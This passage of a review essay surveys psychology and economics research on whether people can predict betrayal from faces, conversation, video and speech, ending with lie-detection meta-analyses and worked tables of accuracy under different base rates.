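A correlation of .14 would be of little use to a trustor. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 partners, 25 of whom will betray, it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.33. A judge with that ability who suspected 25 people would catch about eight betrayers, compared with about six if she chose at random. About 67% of the people she suspected would be honest, compared with about 78% of the rest. Both percentages are above the 50% break-even point in the $10 game, so she should send the money to everyone, regardless of their faces.

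Even this may overstate a single judge's accuracy, because averaging makes a crowd's impression more reliable than one person's. If two judges' ratings correlate at .20, as they did in one of Rule and colleagues' experiments, a single judge's ratings correlate at about .45 with the consensus. If the consensus has an accuracy of .14, a single judge's accuracy would be about .06, unless her departures from the consensus are also informative.

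Foo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy they found is "unlikely to be of practical utility". They also found stronger effects across perceivers for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality or returning money in games. A face may therefore be a better guide to whether a man will start a fight than to whether he will repay a loan. Most of the studies came from Western countries. Foo and colleagues also urge researchers to report their methods more clearly.

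### Fraudsters, trustees and defectors

Some of the earlier evidence for accuracy came from comparing different kinds of photographs. In one earlier study, America's most wanted criminals looked less trustworthy than winners of honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize, but Rule and colleagues suspected that the type of picture was responsible. They showed students 38 Nobel Peace Prize laureates alongside 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested. In police mug shots, the celebrities scored 3.1 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for the laureates. When publicity photographs of the same celebrities were used instead, the two groups scored almost exactly the same. The laureates also looked more trustworthy next to mug shots than next to publicity photographs, though their own pictures had not changed.

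For a fairer comparison, Rule and colleagues collected photographs of 15 executives who had committed fraud, including Ken Lay of Enron and Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, all taken before any arrest or indictment. They compared these with photographs of 15 executives of the same rank who were either the fraudsters' successors or worked at competing companies. Fifty students rated the fraudsters' trustworthiness at 3.85 on average and the others' at 3.97, which was not a significant difference. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that some executives in the comparison group may have committed fraud without being caught, which would make the groups harder to tell apart.

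The result is weaker evidence against the accuracy of judgments from faces than it looks. A gap of 0.12 points is tiny on a seven-point scale, but with these ratings it corresponds to a correlation of about .12, close to Foo and colleagues' average of .14. An experiment would need about 400 faces to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 30 faces, it would probably find no significant difference even if fraudsters do look slightly less trustworthy.

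In another experiment, Rule and colleagues studied cheating on a test, which is closer to an everyday breach of trust. They photographed 46 students, then left each of them alone with a five-minute test and the chance of a $100 prize. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror saw 26 of them cheat by working after the bell. Judges who saw only the photographs could not tell who had cheated, and the correlation between looking trustworthy and cheating was .06. The judges' impressions of how outgoing the students were, based on the same photographs, correlated at .30 with the students' own reports, so the photographs did carry some information about character, though apparently not about cheating.

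Jaeger and colleagues gave people a financial reason to judge well. In their first study, 31 trustees in Zurich played five rounds of a trust game. In each round, the trustor had 12 Swiss francs and could send 10 of them, which were tripled to 30, and the trustee decided how much to return. Nine trustees never returned anything. The average return was 6.78 francs, so trustors who sent the 10 francs lost money on average.

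A separate group of 131 students then acted as trustors, and 56 of them saw the unaltered photographs, cropped to remove hair and jewellery. These 56 sent money 54% of the time. They preferred trustees who looked trustworthy to them, but were no more likely to send money to the trustees who returned more. Over 31 rounds, their choices earned an average of 257 francs. Choosing at random would have earned 260, always trusting 210, and never trusting 310. A trustor who knew only the base rate could therefore have earned more than these students by never sending money.

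Dunning and his co-workers argue that people may send money out of politeness rather than confidence. To account for this, Jaeger and colleagues ran a second study in which 266 students looked at the same trustees and guessed how much each had returned, instead of playing the game themselves. Students earned more for better guesses. Their guesses were unrelated to the actual amounts, and they were no more accurate when they felt confident. Explicit ratings of trustworthiness had a very small positive relation to the amounts returned in the first study but not in the second.

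Jaeger and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. In the first study, the Bayes factor favoured no accuracy over some accuracy by 34.5 to 1. This probably overstates the evidence, because the formula favours the simpler hypothesis more strongly as the number of observations grows. The calculation treated each of the 1,736 decisions as an observation, although they all concerned the same 31 trustees. Counting trustees instead would reduce the figure to about 4.5 to 1. The experiment is good evidence that these trustors gained nothing from these photographs, but weaker evidence about faces in general.

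A larger group of judges did hardly better with photographs of people who had played a prisoner's dilemma. For *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (2024), Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano recruited 300 people in Spain through an online platform. Each saw 20 faces, half of them belonging to cooperators and half to defectors, and earned 20 pence for every correct judgment. The researchers told the judges about the even split. The judges were right 50.8% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

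The judges recognised 53.7% of the cooperators but only 47.9% of the defectors. Lohse and colleagues report that the first figure is significantly above chance and the second significantly below it, and suggest that defectors' faces hide their type. A simpler reading is that the judges leaned slightly towards calling people cooperative, which raised the first figure and lowered the second. If the task is scored as spotting defectors, the judges had a detection rate of 47.9% and a false alarm rate of 46.3%, which gives a d′ of about 0.04.

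There is also little sign that the average hid a few skilled judges. The best judge got 16 of 20 right and the worst got 5. If 300 people guessed at random, we would expect one or two to score 16 or more and about six to score 5 or less. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.17, slightly below the 2.24 expected from guessing.

The judges did, however, tend to see men with more masculine features and people with asymmetrical faces as defectors. These cues could not have helped them, because Lohse and colleagues had selected the 40 photographs so that cooperators and defectors matched on both features. They also cite earlier research in which people with more symmetrical faces cooperated less often. If that is right, judges who trust symmetrical faces would do worse with an ordinary sample.

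### The case for intuition

Some researchers believe that people can read trustworthiness from a face as long as they don't think about it. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys argued this in *The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* (2013), which reports five trust game studies. By "modular" they mean that detection is a separate mental process that needs no reasoning. Detection took no effort, and more intelligent participants were no better at it. Photographs that included hair and clothing made participants less accurate because they encouraged conscious judgments. Yet most participants preferred to use such photographs when given the choice.

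If this is correct, many studies may have found no accuracy because they gave people too much to look at or too much time. It would also explain why someone can have a useful hunch and then talk themselves out of it. But the claimed skill is small. Jaeger and colleagues put the accuracy in this line of research at about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Skeptics also question the evidence because several of the studies used the same set of photographs, so their results aren't independent. Some later studies chose the photographs that people had previously judged most accurately, which makes success likely without showing that the skill extends to other faces. The conditions for success have also varied between studies. Bonnefon and his co-authors found greater accuracy for women's faces, and only in cropped photographs, while another team found it for men's faces, in photographs that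 still showed the hair.

Jaeger and colleagues tested the claim about cropping directly. In their second study, 174 students saw cropped photographs and 92 saw the full pictures. Neither group's guesses were related to what the trustees had returned, and the trustee's gender made no difference. Like the rest of their work, this test used pictures of the same 31 trustees, so it could have missed a small effect that depends on which faces are shown.

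To test intuition, Lohse and colleagues also asked about half of their judges to answer within five seconds and the rest to wait at least that long. The fast group was right 51.8% of the time and the slow group 49.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With men's faces alone, the fast group scored 54.1% and the slow group 48.5%, a significant difference. With women's faces, the slow group did slightly better. One might expect dividing the data several ways to produce an advantage for one gender and not the other by chance. Lohse and colleagues also concede that five seconds is long enough for conscious thought.

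There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that faces are reliable. If a certain kind of face marked honest people, anyone born with it who was willing to cheat could exploit everyone's trust. Over generations such cheats would prosper, and the face would stop indicating honesty. Rezlescu and colleagues note that bone structure is harder to fake than a haircut or a smile, but a cheat born with an honest-looking face doesn't need to fake it. Lohse and colleagues reply that any surviving signs should be subtle, because cheats with obvious signs would never find victims. Their argument is consistent with a very small correlation between faces and trustworthiness, but almost as consistent with none.

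Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?* and were more cautious. They concluded that people have a small ability to recognise cooperators after meeting them or watching them on video, but find it harder with pictures. They still thought that any success with pictures comes from intuition.

### Living up to one's face

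A face could also help predict trustworthiness without any biological link between features and character. Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, propose that people who look trustworthy or untrustworthy are treated that way throughout their lives, come to expect it and behave accordingly.

In one test, 90 business students played ten rounds of a bluffing game, each round with a different classmate. A player drew a card marked "high" or "low", decided whether to lie about it, and told the partner it was one or the other. The two then spent a few minutes trying to convince each other of their honesty. If the partner believed the player, the player earned 10 points for a truth and 20 for a lie. A partner who believed a lie lost 20 points.

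Two days earlier, the researchers had photographed the students with neutral expressions, and people recruited online had rated the pictures for trustworthiness. Students who looked more trustworthy told the truth more often, with a correlation of .22. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with about 12 percentage points more honesty. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 to 24 percentage points.

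The students had also predicted how often their partners would believe them and how often they themselves would be honest. Those with more trustworthy-looking faces expected to be believed more often. Those who expected to be believed more often intended to be more honest, and those who intended to be honest usually were. The theory predicts this pattern, whereas a purely opportunistic player would lie most when expecting to be believed.

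The chain does not show what caused what. Students who had already decided to be honest may have expected trust for that reason, and the researchers measured both predictions in the same session. Slepian and Ames suggest a better test, in which researchers change how much trust people expect and observe whether their honesty changes.

They believe they found accuracy, and Rule and colleagues did not, because they observed each person ten times, face to face, instead of relying on a single act such as a crime. Repetition does make behaviour easier to measure, but Jaeger and colleagues averaged five decisions per trustee and still found no accuracy. The setting may explain the difference, since the trustees in Jaeger and colleagues' study never faced the people who trusted them and had less reason to think about how they looked. If so, faces would predict honesty mainly where people can see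 each other. Even there, a correlation of .22 would leave 95% of the variation in honesty unexplained.

### When the photograph gets in the way

In one of the earlier experiments that Jaeger and colleagues cite as finding no accuracy, judges received a useful fact along with each photograph. The photographs came from a version of the trust game played by pairs of men in Munich, who each started with €9. The first player could send all of his money or none, and any money sent in either direction doubled. The second player then decided how much of his own €9 to send to the first, so he could be generous even to someone who had sent him nothing.

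In Konstanz, 28 judges looked at photographs of 54 men who had been second players and guessed how much each had sent back. The judges also knew whether the first player had trusted each man with money, as had happened to 41 of the 54. Across all 54 men, the average guesses correlated at .51 with the real amounts, because the judges rightly expected men who had been trusted to return the favour by sending more back. Among the 41 trusted men, the correlation fell to .06, so seeing the faces had added almost nothing to the judges' accuracy.

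The photographs seem to have made some judges less accurate. A judge who ignored them and assumed that every trusted man would send something back, and that every man who was not trusted would send nothing, would have been right about 39 of the 54 men. Ten of the 28 judges did significantly worse than this rule, and none did significantly better. The judges expected more from attractive men and somewhat less from men with wide faces, but neither feature was related to what the men sent back.

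## Predicting a stranger's choice after meeting or watching them

People who meet can ask each other questions, notice hesitation and exchange promises. If anyone can pick out a betrayer among strangers, it should therefore be easier after half an hour of talk than after seeing a photograph.

### Talking before an announced game

The best-known test is *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay report in *We can see inside* that groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The 99 participants also predicted what their partners would do. If both players cooperated, each earned $2, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the other player earned nothing.

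Frank, Gilovich and Regan describe how they kept such choices secret in a companion article, *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). Players chose in separate rooms, then received a single payment that combined their earnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out from it who had defected. Even so, Sparks and colleagues doubt that students who have just chatted with others from their own university ever feel sure that a game will have no consequences.

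The players knew about the game while they talked, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to pose as a cooperator. A defector earns $3 if the partner cooperates but only $1 if the partner defects too. Players who learn about the game only after talking have had nothing to hide. A judge who can read them may still be unable to read someone who is putting on an act, as a fraudster does.

Announcing the game also lets people talk about it. The players in Frank's prediction experiment could make promises, though nobody could enforce them. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* that this makes detecting defectors more like detecting liars.

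Frank and his colleagues calculated that the players' predictions were 11 percentage points more accurate than chance. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) object to how Frank's team defined chance. The team's benchmark was the score a judge would get if her "cooperate" and "defect" predictions were assigned to partners at random. Suppose that 75 of 100 partners cooperate and a judge predicts that 80 will. Random assignment would make her right about 65 of them. If she is right about 75, she beats the benchmark by 10 points, but she would have done just as well by predicting cooperation every time. Belot and colleagues conclude that Frank's participants did no better than someone who always gave the more common answer.

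This is a fair objection to the claim that the predictions were useful, but it does not show that the players had no insight. The odds ratio is a better measure of insight than the percentage correct.

### Six experiments combined

Sparks and colleagues calculated that odds ratio across six experiments, combining Frank's study with one by Jeannette Brosig (2002), one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), and three of their own. In all six, students learned the rules of the prisoner's dilemma, talked with their partners for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four, then played and made predictions. The combined odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The odds that a judge predicted cooperation were therefore about twice as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected.

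The individual results differed a good deal. Sparks and colleagues' first experiment found no sign of accuracy, with an odds ratio of 0.90, while their second gave 2.19 and their third 4.00. Brosig's data gave 2.58. About 79% of the variation between the six results seems to reflect real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true odds ratio in another experiment of this kind could be between about 0.7 and 7. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting.

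The cause of the differences is unclear. The experiment that found no effect had the largest groups, of three or four people, so each player may have had less chance to study the others. In Sparks and colleagues' third experiment, players learned what their partners had chosen, which gave them more reason to worry about their reputations, but leaving that experiment out lowers the combined odds ratio only slightly, to 1.99. Some players in Sparks and colleagues' experiments already knew each other, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Brosig's participants were right every time about people they knew, yet removing those few predictions lowered her odds ratio only from 2.58 to 2.34.

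The researchers left out players who told their partners they would defect. In every known case the partner believed them, so including these players would have made partners look more perceptive. The estimate therefore applies to people who said they would cooperate or didn't reveal their plans, who are the people a trustor needs help predicting.

Suppose a judge's predictions have an odds ratio of about 2.2, and 25 of her 100 partners will defect. She predicts cooperation from half of the defectors and 69% of the cooperators, rates invented to fit the odds ratio and not taken from any of the experiments. She therefore suspects 12 or 13 of the defectors, but also about 23 of the 75 cooperators. Her predictions of defection are right about 35% of the time. Her predictions of cooperation are right about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who knows only the base rate.

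| Odds ratio | Defectors suspected | Cooperators suspected | Chance that a suspect defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 (low end of the interval) | 50% | 43% | 28% |
| 2.2 (about the average) | 50% | 31% | 35% |
| 3.57 (high end of the interval) | 50% | 22% | 43% |

Even at the high end, most of the people this judge suspects would have cooperated. Her d′ at the average odds ratio is about 0.5, somewhat better than the 0.33 implied by the average accuracy of judgments from faces. Sparks and colleagues found that the real players predicted cooperation too often, so they were less suspicious than she is.

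### Small talk before a surprise game

Manson and colleagues tested whether people could spot defectors after an ordinary first meeting. They recruited 105 students in California for a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers" and had them chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. The students learned only after the chat that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group. In each game, a student could keep $3 or transfer it to the partner, who would receive double. The students then guessed what their partners had done, earning $1 for each correct guess.

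The students made 109 correct guesses out of 206, and chance would have produced 108. Since 66% of the choices were cooperative, a student who always guessed "transfer" would have been right far more often. The published figures imply an odds ratio of about 1.04, with a rough 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.9. This result is hard to reconcile with the average from the announced games, but it does not rule out a weak ability to predict choices.

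The shorter conversation is an unlikely explanation, because players in Brosig's and Reed's studies also talked for only ten minutes at a time. The announcement of the game seems a more likely one. Judges have done better when players knew about the game, even though knowing gives defectors a motive to pretend, which should make them harder to spot. Perhaps players reveal their intentions when they talk about the game, and this helps judges more than the pretending hinders them.

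The order of the questions may also have mattered. Manson's students had already made their own choices when they guessed their partners', and 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice. Students who had just kept the money may have preferred to think that their partners had done the same. Reed's participants made their predictions before choosing. Manson and colleagues could not tell from the reports which order Frank and Brosig had used.

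These conversations contained clues to who would defect. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits were more likely to defect against partners who interrupted them often, or with whom they had found nothing in common, such as a shared friend. The partners did not notice this. In one analysis that controlled for the partners' own choices, they expected more cooperation from higher-scoring students. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people can be charming, and that the partners had a mistaken idea of what a defector is like.

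Manson's team also tested a set of gestures that David DeSteno and others had linked to selfish play in a similar surprise game: crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face. DeSteno's participants had expected less generosity even from a robot that made these movements. But the gestures did not predict which of the Californian students would defect or which ones others suspected. This weakens the case for reading betrayal from posture, though the two games were not identical. DeSteno's experiment also found, however, that people predicted a partner's generosity better after talking face to face than after chatting online.

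Taking part in a conversation might distract people from judging it, so Manson and colleagues showed the recordings to outsiders. Seventy viewers who watched without knowing that a game had followed made 228 correct guesses out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Another 35 viewers, who knew about the game before they watched, did no better than chance. The uninformed viewers did significantly better than chance when they judged people of the opposite sex, but the researchers had not predicted this and found it only after splitting up the data.

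### Watching players on television

The prizes in these experiments were a few dollars, but Belot and colleagues studied a Dutch game show with a median prize of €1,683. In the final, two contestants talked to each other and then secretly chose to share the prize or grab it. If both shared, they split the money. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. A contestant who expected the other to grab would leave with nothing either way, so grabbing could not protect her. This makes grabbing a clearer sign of greed than defection in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

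Contestants shared 43% of the time. The researchers showed recordings of 69 finals to 169 people, mostly students. Each observer watched four or six finals and estimated the probability that each contestant would share, usually both before and after the speeches. Observers earned more for more accurate estimates.

Viewers' average estimate of the share of contestants who would not grab was exactly right, at 43%. But they gave the contestants they had seen an average 52% chance of not grabbing, so they were more hopeful about individuals than about contestants in general.

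The observers' final estimates of the chance of sharing were 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who grabbed. That figure comes from a statistical model that compares estimates made by the same observer. The raw averages in the paper imply a gap of only about 3 points. When Belot and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of "share", the observers were right 52% of the time. Always predicting "grab" would have been right 57% of the time. The researchers argue that yes-or-no predictions leave out some of what people know, because an observer who moves from 20% to 40% has learned something but still predicts "grab".

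Observers used some cues that predicted sharing. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men of similar age and standing in the game, and observers raised their estimates for women by 8 points. Observers correctly ignored age and attractiveness, but missed that contestants who had contributed more of the prize money were less likely to share it.

The most useful cue was a volunteered promise to share. About 73% of contestants who made one did share, compared with 28% of those who made no promise. Observers' estimates were only about 5 points higher for the first group than for the second. Someone who predicted "share" after every volunteered promise and "grab" otherwise would have been right about 73% of the time. That rule is based on hindsight, but the observers could hear the same promises and were much less accurate. They also could not tell which of these promises were false.

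Sometimes the host asked contestants directly whether they would share. Nearly all said yes, but only 26% of those who promised when asked kept their word. Belot and colleagues report that observers could tell the honest answers from the lies. Before the speeches, observers gave contestants who would answer honestly a 43% chance of sharing and those who would lie a 56% chance. Afterwards, they gave the honest contestants a 53% chance and the liars 52%.

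The answers moved the observers' estimates in the right direction, but only enough to cancel an earlier mistake, so the observers ended up trusting the liars and the honest contestants almost equally. Observers also tended to make less extreme estimates whatever they heard, which could explain part of this change, although Belot and colleagues say the result holds when they account for it. The sample is also small, as only about five contestants gave the host an honest promise.

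### Videos with and without sound

A series of French experiments separated what people say from how they look while saying it. In these games, the trustor could either take €5, which also gave the trustee €5, or rely on the trustee. If the trustor relied on them, the trustee could either keep €14 and leave the trustor with nothing, or accept €10 and roll a die that gave the trustor a five-in-six chance of €12. Before choosing, each trustee gave a short speech to a room of six trustors in Nice.

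Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki (2019), in *Preferences for observable information in a strategic setting*, asked 132 people in Lyon to predict these trustees' choices. One group watched the speeches with sound and was right 55.4% of the time. Another group saw photographs, and a third watched the trustees read aloud from a printer manual. Both were right about 48% of the time. All three groups would have done better by predicting that every trustee would roll the die, because 61% did. Still, the group that heard the speeches could tell the trustees apart to some extent, predicting a roll for 58% of those who rolled and 49% of those who didn't, an odds ratio of about 1.4.

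People expected the speeches to reveal much more. When the researchers asked 145 other people how accurate the predictions had been, their average guess for the speeches was 70%. Someone with that much faith in a short speech would turn down useful information, such as a reference, to hear the speech instead.

In *Predicting Trustworthiness Across Cultures* (Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki, 2021), 273 people in Lyon and Osaka judged 26 of the same trustees from photographs, the printer-manual videos or the speeches, this time with the sound off. Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in all six combinations of city and material. Only the Japanese group that watched the silent speeches told trustworthy trustees from the others. They predicted that 42% of the trustworthy trustees and 36% of the rest would roll. French viewers of the silent speeches predicted that 50% of each would roll.

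It would be surprising if Japanese people could read French speakers better than French people can, because an earlier experiment by Tognetti and others suggested that people are better at judging people from their own culture. In that experiment, Japanese viewers could recognise altruistic Japanese people in silent videos and French viewers could not. Zylbersztejn and his co-authors suggest that people attend mainly to words when they watch someone from their own culture, and more to gestures when they watch a foreigner.

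The new result may also be a fluke. If nobody had any skill, there would still be roughly a 9% chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look this convincing. All the viewers also judged the same 26 people, and the direct comparison between the French and Japanese viewers of the silent speeches was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The evidence for an effect of sound is stronger. When French viewers could hear the speeches, they predicted a roll from 66% of the trustworthy trustees and 48% of the others. This difference was significant even when the researchers counted each trustee, rather than each prediction, as one observation.

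### What the judges may be picking up

Frank's explanation is that emotions such as sympathy make people cooperate against their immediate interest and also show in their faces and voices. Defectors who do not feel these emotions find them hard to fake. Consistent with this, Reed's team found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than those who showed contempt.

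But as with honest-looking faces, defectors who could copy such signals could exploit them, and Manson and colleagues argue that evolution would favour any change that made copying easier. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the result as an arms race between the ability to read other people's intentions and the ability to manipulate them, which could end in a standoff. That would explain why judges are only slightly better than chance. The silent videos give Frank's theory little support, since they showed the speakers' expressions and gestures but did not help French viewers.

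Players' predictions might also tend to match their partners' choices even if players cannot tell which partner is more likely to defect. Suppose that half of all groups get on well, and their members each cooperate 90% of the time and predict cooperation 90% of the time. In the other groups, both figures are 60%. Within each group, predictions are unrelated to choices. Pooling all the groups would still produce an odds ratio of about 1.8, because the people who expect cooperation are mostly in the groups where it is more common. Sparks and colleagues adjusted for repeated predictions by the same people, but that adjustment does not rule out this effect. To rule it out, researchers would have to check whether players can pick out the defector when only one of their two partners cooperates.

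A shared mood cannot explain the television results, because the observers never met the contestants. It did not seem to affect Manson's students either, since their guesses about the same player's choice agreed no more often than expected by chance. But the students had not discussed the game, so they had no opportunity to form a common expectation about it.

Promises explain more of the evidence. In the French experiments, 71% of trustees who promised to roll the die did so, compared with 50% of the rest. Viewers who could hear the speeches predicted a roll from 64% of those who promised and 46% of those who did not, so they gave promises about the right weight. The predictive value of promises would also explain why judges do better when players know about the game and why the French viewers needed the sound.

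Yet a promise can separate honest people from defectors only if some people decline to make one. Frank and colleagues recorded several of the groups in which players could make promises, and every player in the recorded groups promised every partner to cooperate. Players defected in more than a quarter of their choices in that version of the game. If the unrecorded groups talked in the same way, most of the defectors had first promised to cooperate.

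## Detecting lies and weighing promises

When everyone makes the same promise, it helps a listener only if she can tell who means it. That requires detecting lies, which psychologists have studied since at least the 1940s.

### Lies about the future

Someone who has already decided to betray usually has to hide it, because the trustor would not hand over the money or the secret if she knew his plan. Granhag (2010), in *On the Psycho-Legal Study of True and False Intentions*, describes an informant who told American intelligence officers that he had vital information about Osama bin Laden's right-hand man. They believed him and let him into a CIA base in Afghanistan without a strip search. He then set off a bomb that killed eight people, including some of those officers.

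Other betrayals involve no lie. A borrower may intend to repay a loan and change his mind once he has the money. Suppose that 25 of 100 borrowers will deliberately keep the money, but only 15 of them already plan to when they ask for it. A perfect lie detector would catch those 15 and clear the other ten, who mean it when they promise to repay.

Granhag roughly estimates that legal psychologists had written more than 400 reports on deception by 2010. The main lines of research dealt only with what people said they had done, which he finds remarkable given how often border guards and police officers have to judge what someone is about to do. Researchers probably focused on the past partly because they can verify those lies more easily. An experimenter who watched a student cheat on a test knows that the student's denial is false. But if a man says he will do one thing and then does another,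 he may have lied or changed his mind, and Granhag points out that it can be very hard to tell which.

His solution is to assign the intentions, so that the researchers know who is lying. Half of the participants plan an innocent errand, such as shopping at a mall. The other half plan a mock crime, such as leaving illegal material in the same mall, and prepare a cover story. Before anyone can act, the researchers stop them and ask about their plans. The drawback is that the liars lie because an experimenter told them to. The design shows how a false plan sounds, but not how people behave when they are tempted to betray someone.

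One early experiment suggested that people are better at detecting lies about intentions than lies about past actions. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2011), in *A comparison between lying about intentions and past activities*, sent participants to collect a package and deliver it. According to a review by Feijoo Fernández and Halty (2018), *La intención es lo que cuenta*, two agents questioned each participant before the delivery and two more questioned them afterwards. Participants told the truth to the friendly agent in each pair and lied to the hostile one. People who later judged these interviews correctly classified 55% of the accounts of past actions and 70% of the statements about intentions.

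This is odd, because the interviews contained more clues to the lies about the past. Those lies were less detailed and less plausible than the true accounts, while the false intentions were less plausible but no less detailed. The study tested only one kind of errand, so it is weak evidence that people usually detect false intentions 70% of the time.

A larger study was less encouraging. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 true and false answers about people's own plans. A computer program classified 69% of them correctly. Human judges who saw the program's verdicts and could change them did not improve accuracy, and a later summary of the study reports that their changes reduced it to chance.

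### Slightly better than a coin

Far more evidence exists on lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Deciding on the spot, without training or equipment, they were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

People judge 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies. Bond and DePaulo put the average d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, at 0.24 and the odds ratio at 1.46. People did better at predicting a partner's cooperation in the six experiments that Sparks and colleagues combined, where the odds ratio was 2.19. Those players could use anything their partner had said about the game and did not have to decide whether any particular statement was false.

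People seem to detect lies well in few settings. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of judges, but nearly half of the variation between groups was sampling error. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for that error, the standard deviation between groups was about 4.5 percentage points, so most groups should have a true accuracy between roughly 45% and 63%.

People can also score well on lie-detection tests by luck. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements. If all of them guessed, about four would still get at least 11 right (69%). Bond and DePaulo think chance most likely explains the occasional report of 70% accuracy, because such scores come from short tests and from only some of the people tested. Someone who once saw through a liar may also have been lucky.

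Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts did no better than other people at judging the same statements. The difference was 0.025 standard deviations in favour of the non-experts, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes an expert advantage larger than about 0.06. Across all the studies, experts were somewhat more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for non-experts. But the experts in these studies had only a brief statement from a stranger, whereas a detective or an auditor can normally ask for documents and come back the next day.

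Bond and DePaulo also found that judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only listened and 54% for those who could both see and hear. This agrees with the French experiments on speeches with and without sound. Judges were right 56% of the time when they had already seen something of the speaker and 52% when they had not. Lies that the speaker had time to prepare were harder to detect, which favours anyone who plans a betrayal.

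People are also more inclined to believe someone who is talking to them, and the victim of a swindle has usually talked with the swindler. In studies, judges who were the speaker's conversation partner called 65% of statements true, while outside observers called 56% true. Controlled experiments found no reliable difference in accuracy between partners and observers.

Speakers who had a strong motive to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of the speakers who had nothing special at stake and 47% of those with a strong motive. An honest borrower who badly needs a loan may therefore look less honest than one who could do without it.

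### Weak clues

Many people believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact. If such beliefs are why people misjudge who is lying, teaching them the right signs should make them much more accurate, but if there are hardly any good signs, what people believe should make little difference.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the two explanations with a framework that psychologists call the lens model. A judge cannot observe honesty directly, so she relies on cues such as hesitation or vagueness. Each cue has some correlation with actual lying and some correlation with the judge's verdict. In a simplified form of the model, her accuracy is the product of three numbers:

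accuracy = cue strength × cue matching × consistency

Cue strength is how well the best combination of cues predicts lying. Cue matching is how closely a judge's way of combining the cues agrees with that best combination, and consistency is how reliably her verdicts follow the cues. If cue strength is 0.3, matching is a perfect 1 and consistency is 0.7, her verdicts will correlate with the truth at only 0.21, the product of the three. Teaching her about cues cannot help, because she already combines them in the best possible way. Perfect consistency would raise the correlation only to 0.3.

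Hartwig and Bond's results resemble this example. They examined how 66 cues related to judges' verdicts in 153 samples. Judges were more likely to call someone a liar if the person seemed incompetent (a correlation of .59) or ambivalent (.49). Eye contact had little to do with the verdicts (−.15), although people say they rely on it. The cues that made people seem deceptive also tended to accompany real lies, with correlations of .59 and .72 between the two sets in separate analyses. When the researchers combined the cues, what predicted lying very closely matched what predicted the verdicts.

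People mostly use the right cues, but the cues are weak, so training courses improve accuracy only modestly. Hartwig and Bond argue that the better approach is to make liars and honest people behave more differently, for instance through how an interviewer questions them.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that the cues are so weak because most liars feel little guilt for anyone to notice. People imagine liars as anxious and ashamed because they judge other people's lies harshly, but they are much more forgiving of their own, which seem to them small and necessary. This might apply to traitors as well, since someone who feels entitled to the money has no obvious reason to look troubled while he asks for it.

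### The effect of how common lies are

The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes in his truth-default theory that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is true. They start to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. According to Levine, this habit serves people well because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

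Because people lean towards belief, they judge truths more accurately than lies, a difference that Levine calls the veracity effect. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the statements are lies:

accuracy = share honest × truth accuracy + share lying × lie accuracy

With Bond and DePaulo's figures and equal numbers of truths and lies, this gives 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47%, or 54%. In the laboratory, 343 of the 384 groups of judges faced exactly that even split. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and discusses this reliance on even splits. Few people are lied to half the time, so the 54% figure describes accuracy in the experiments better than accuracy in daily life.

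The table applies the same 47% and 61% to other shares of lies.

| Share of statements that are lies | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Chance that a verdict of "lie" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

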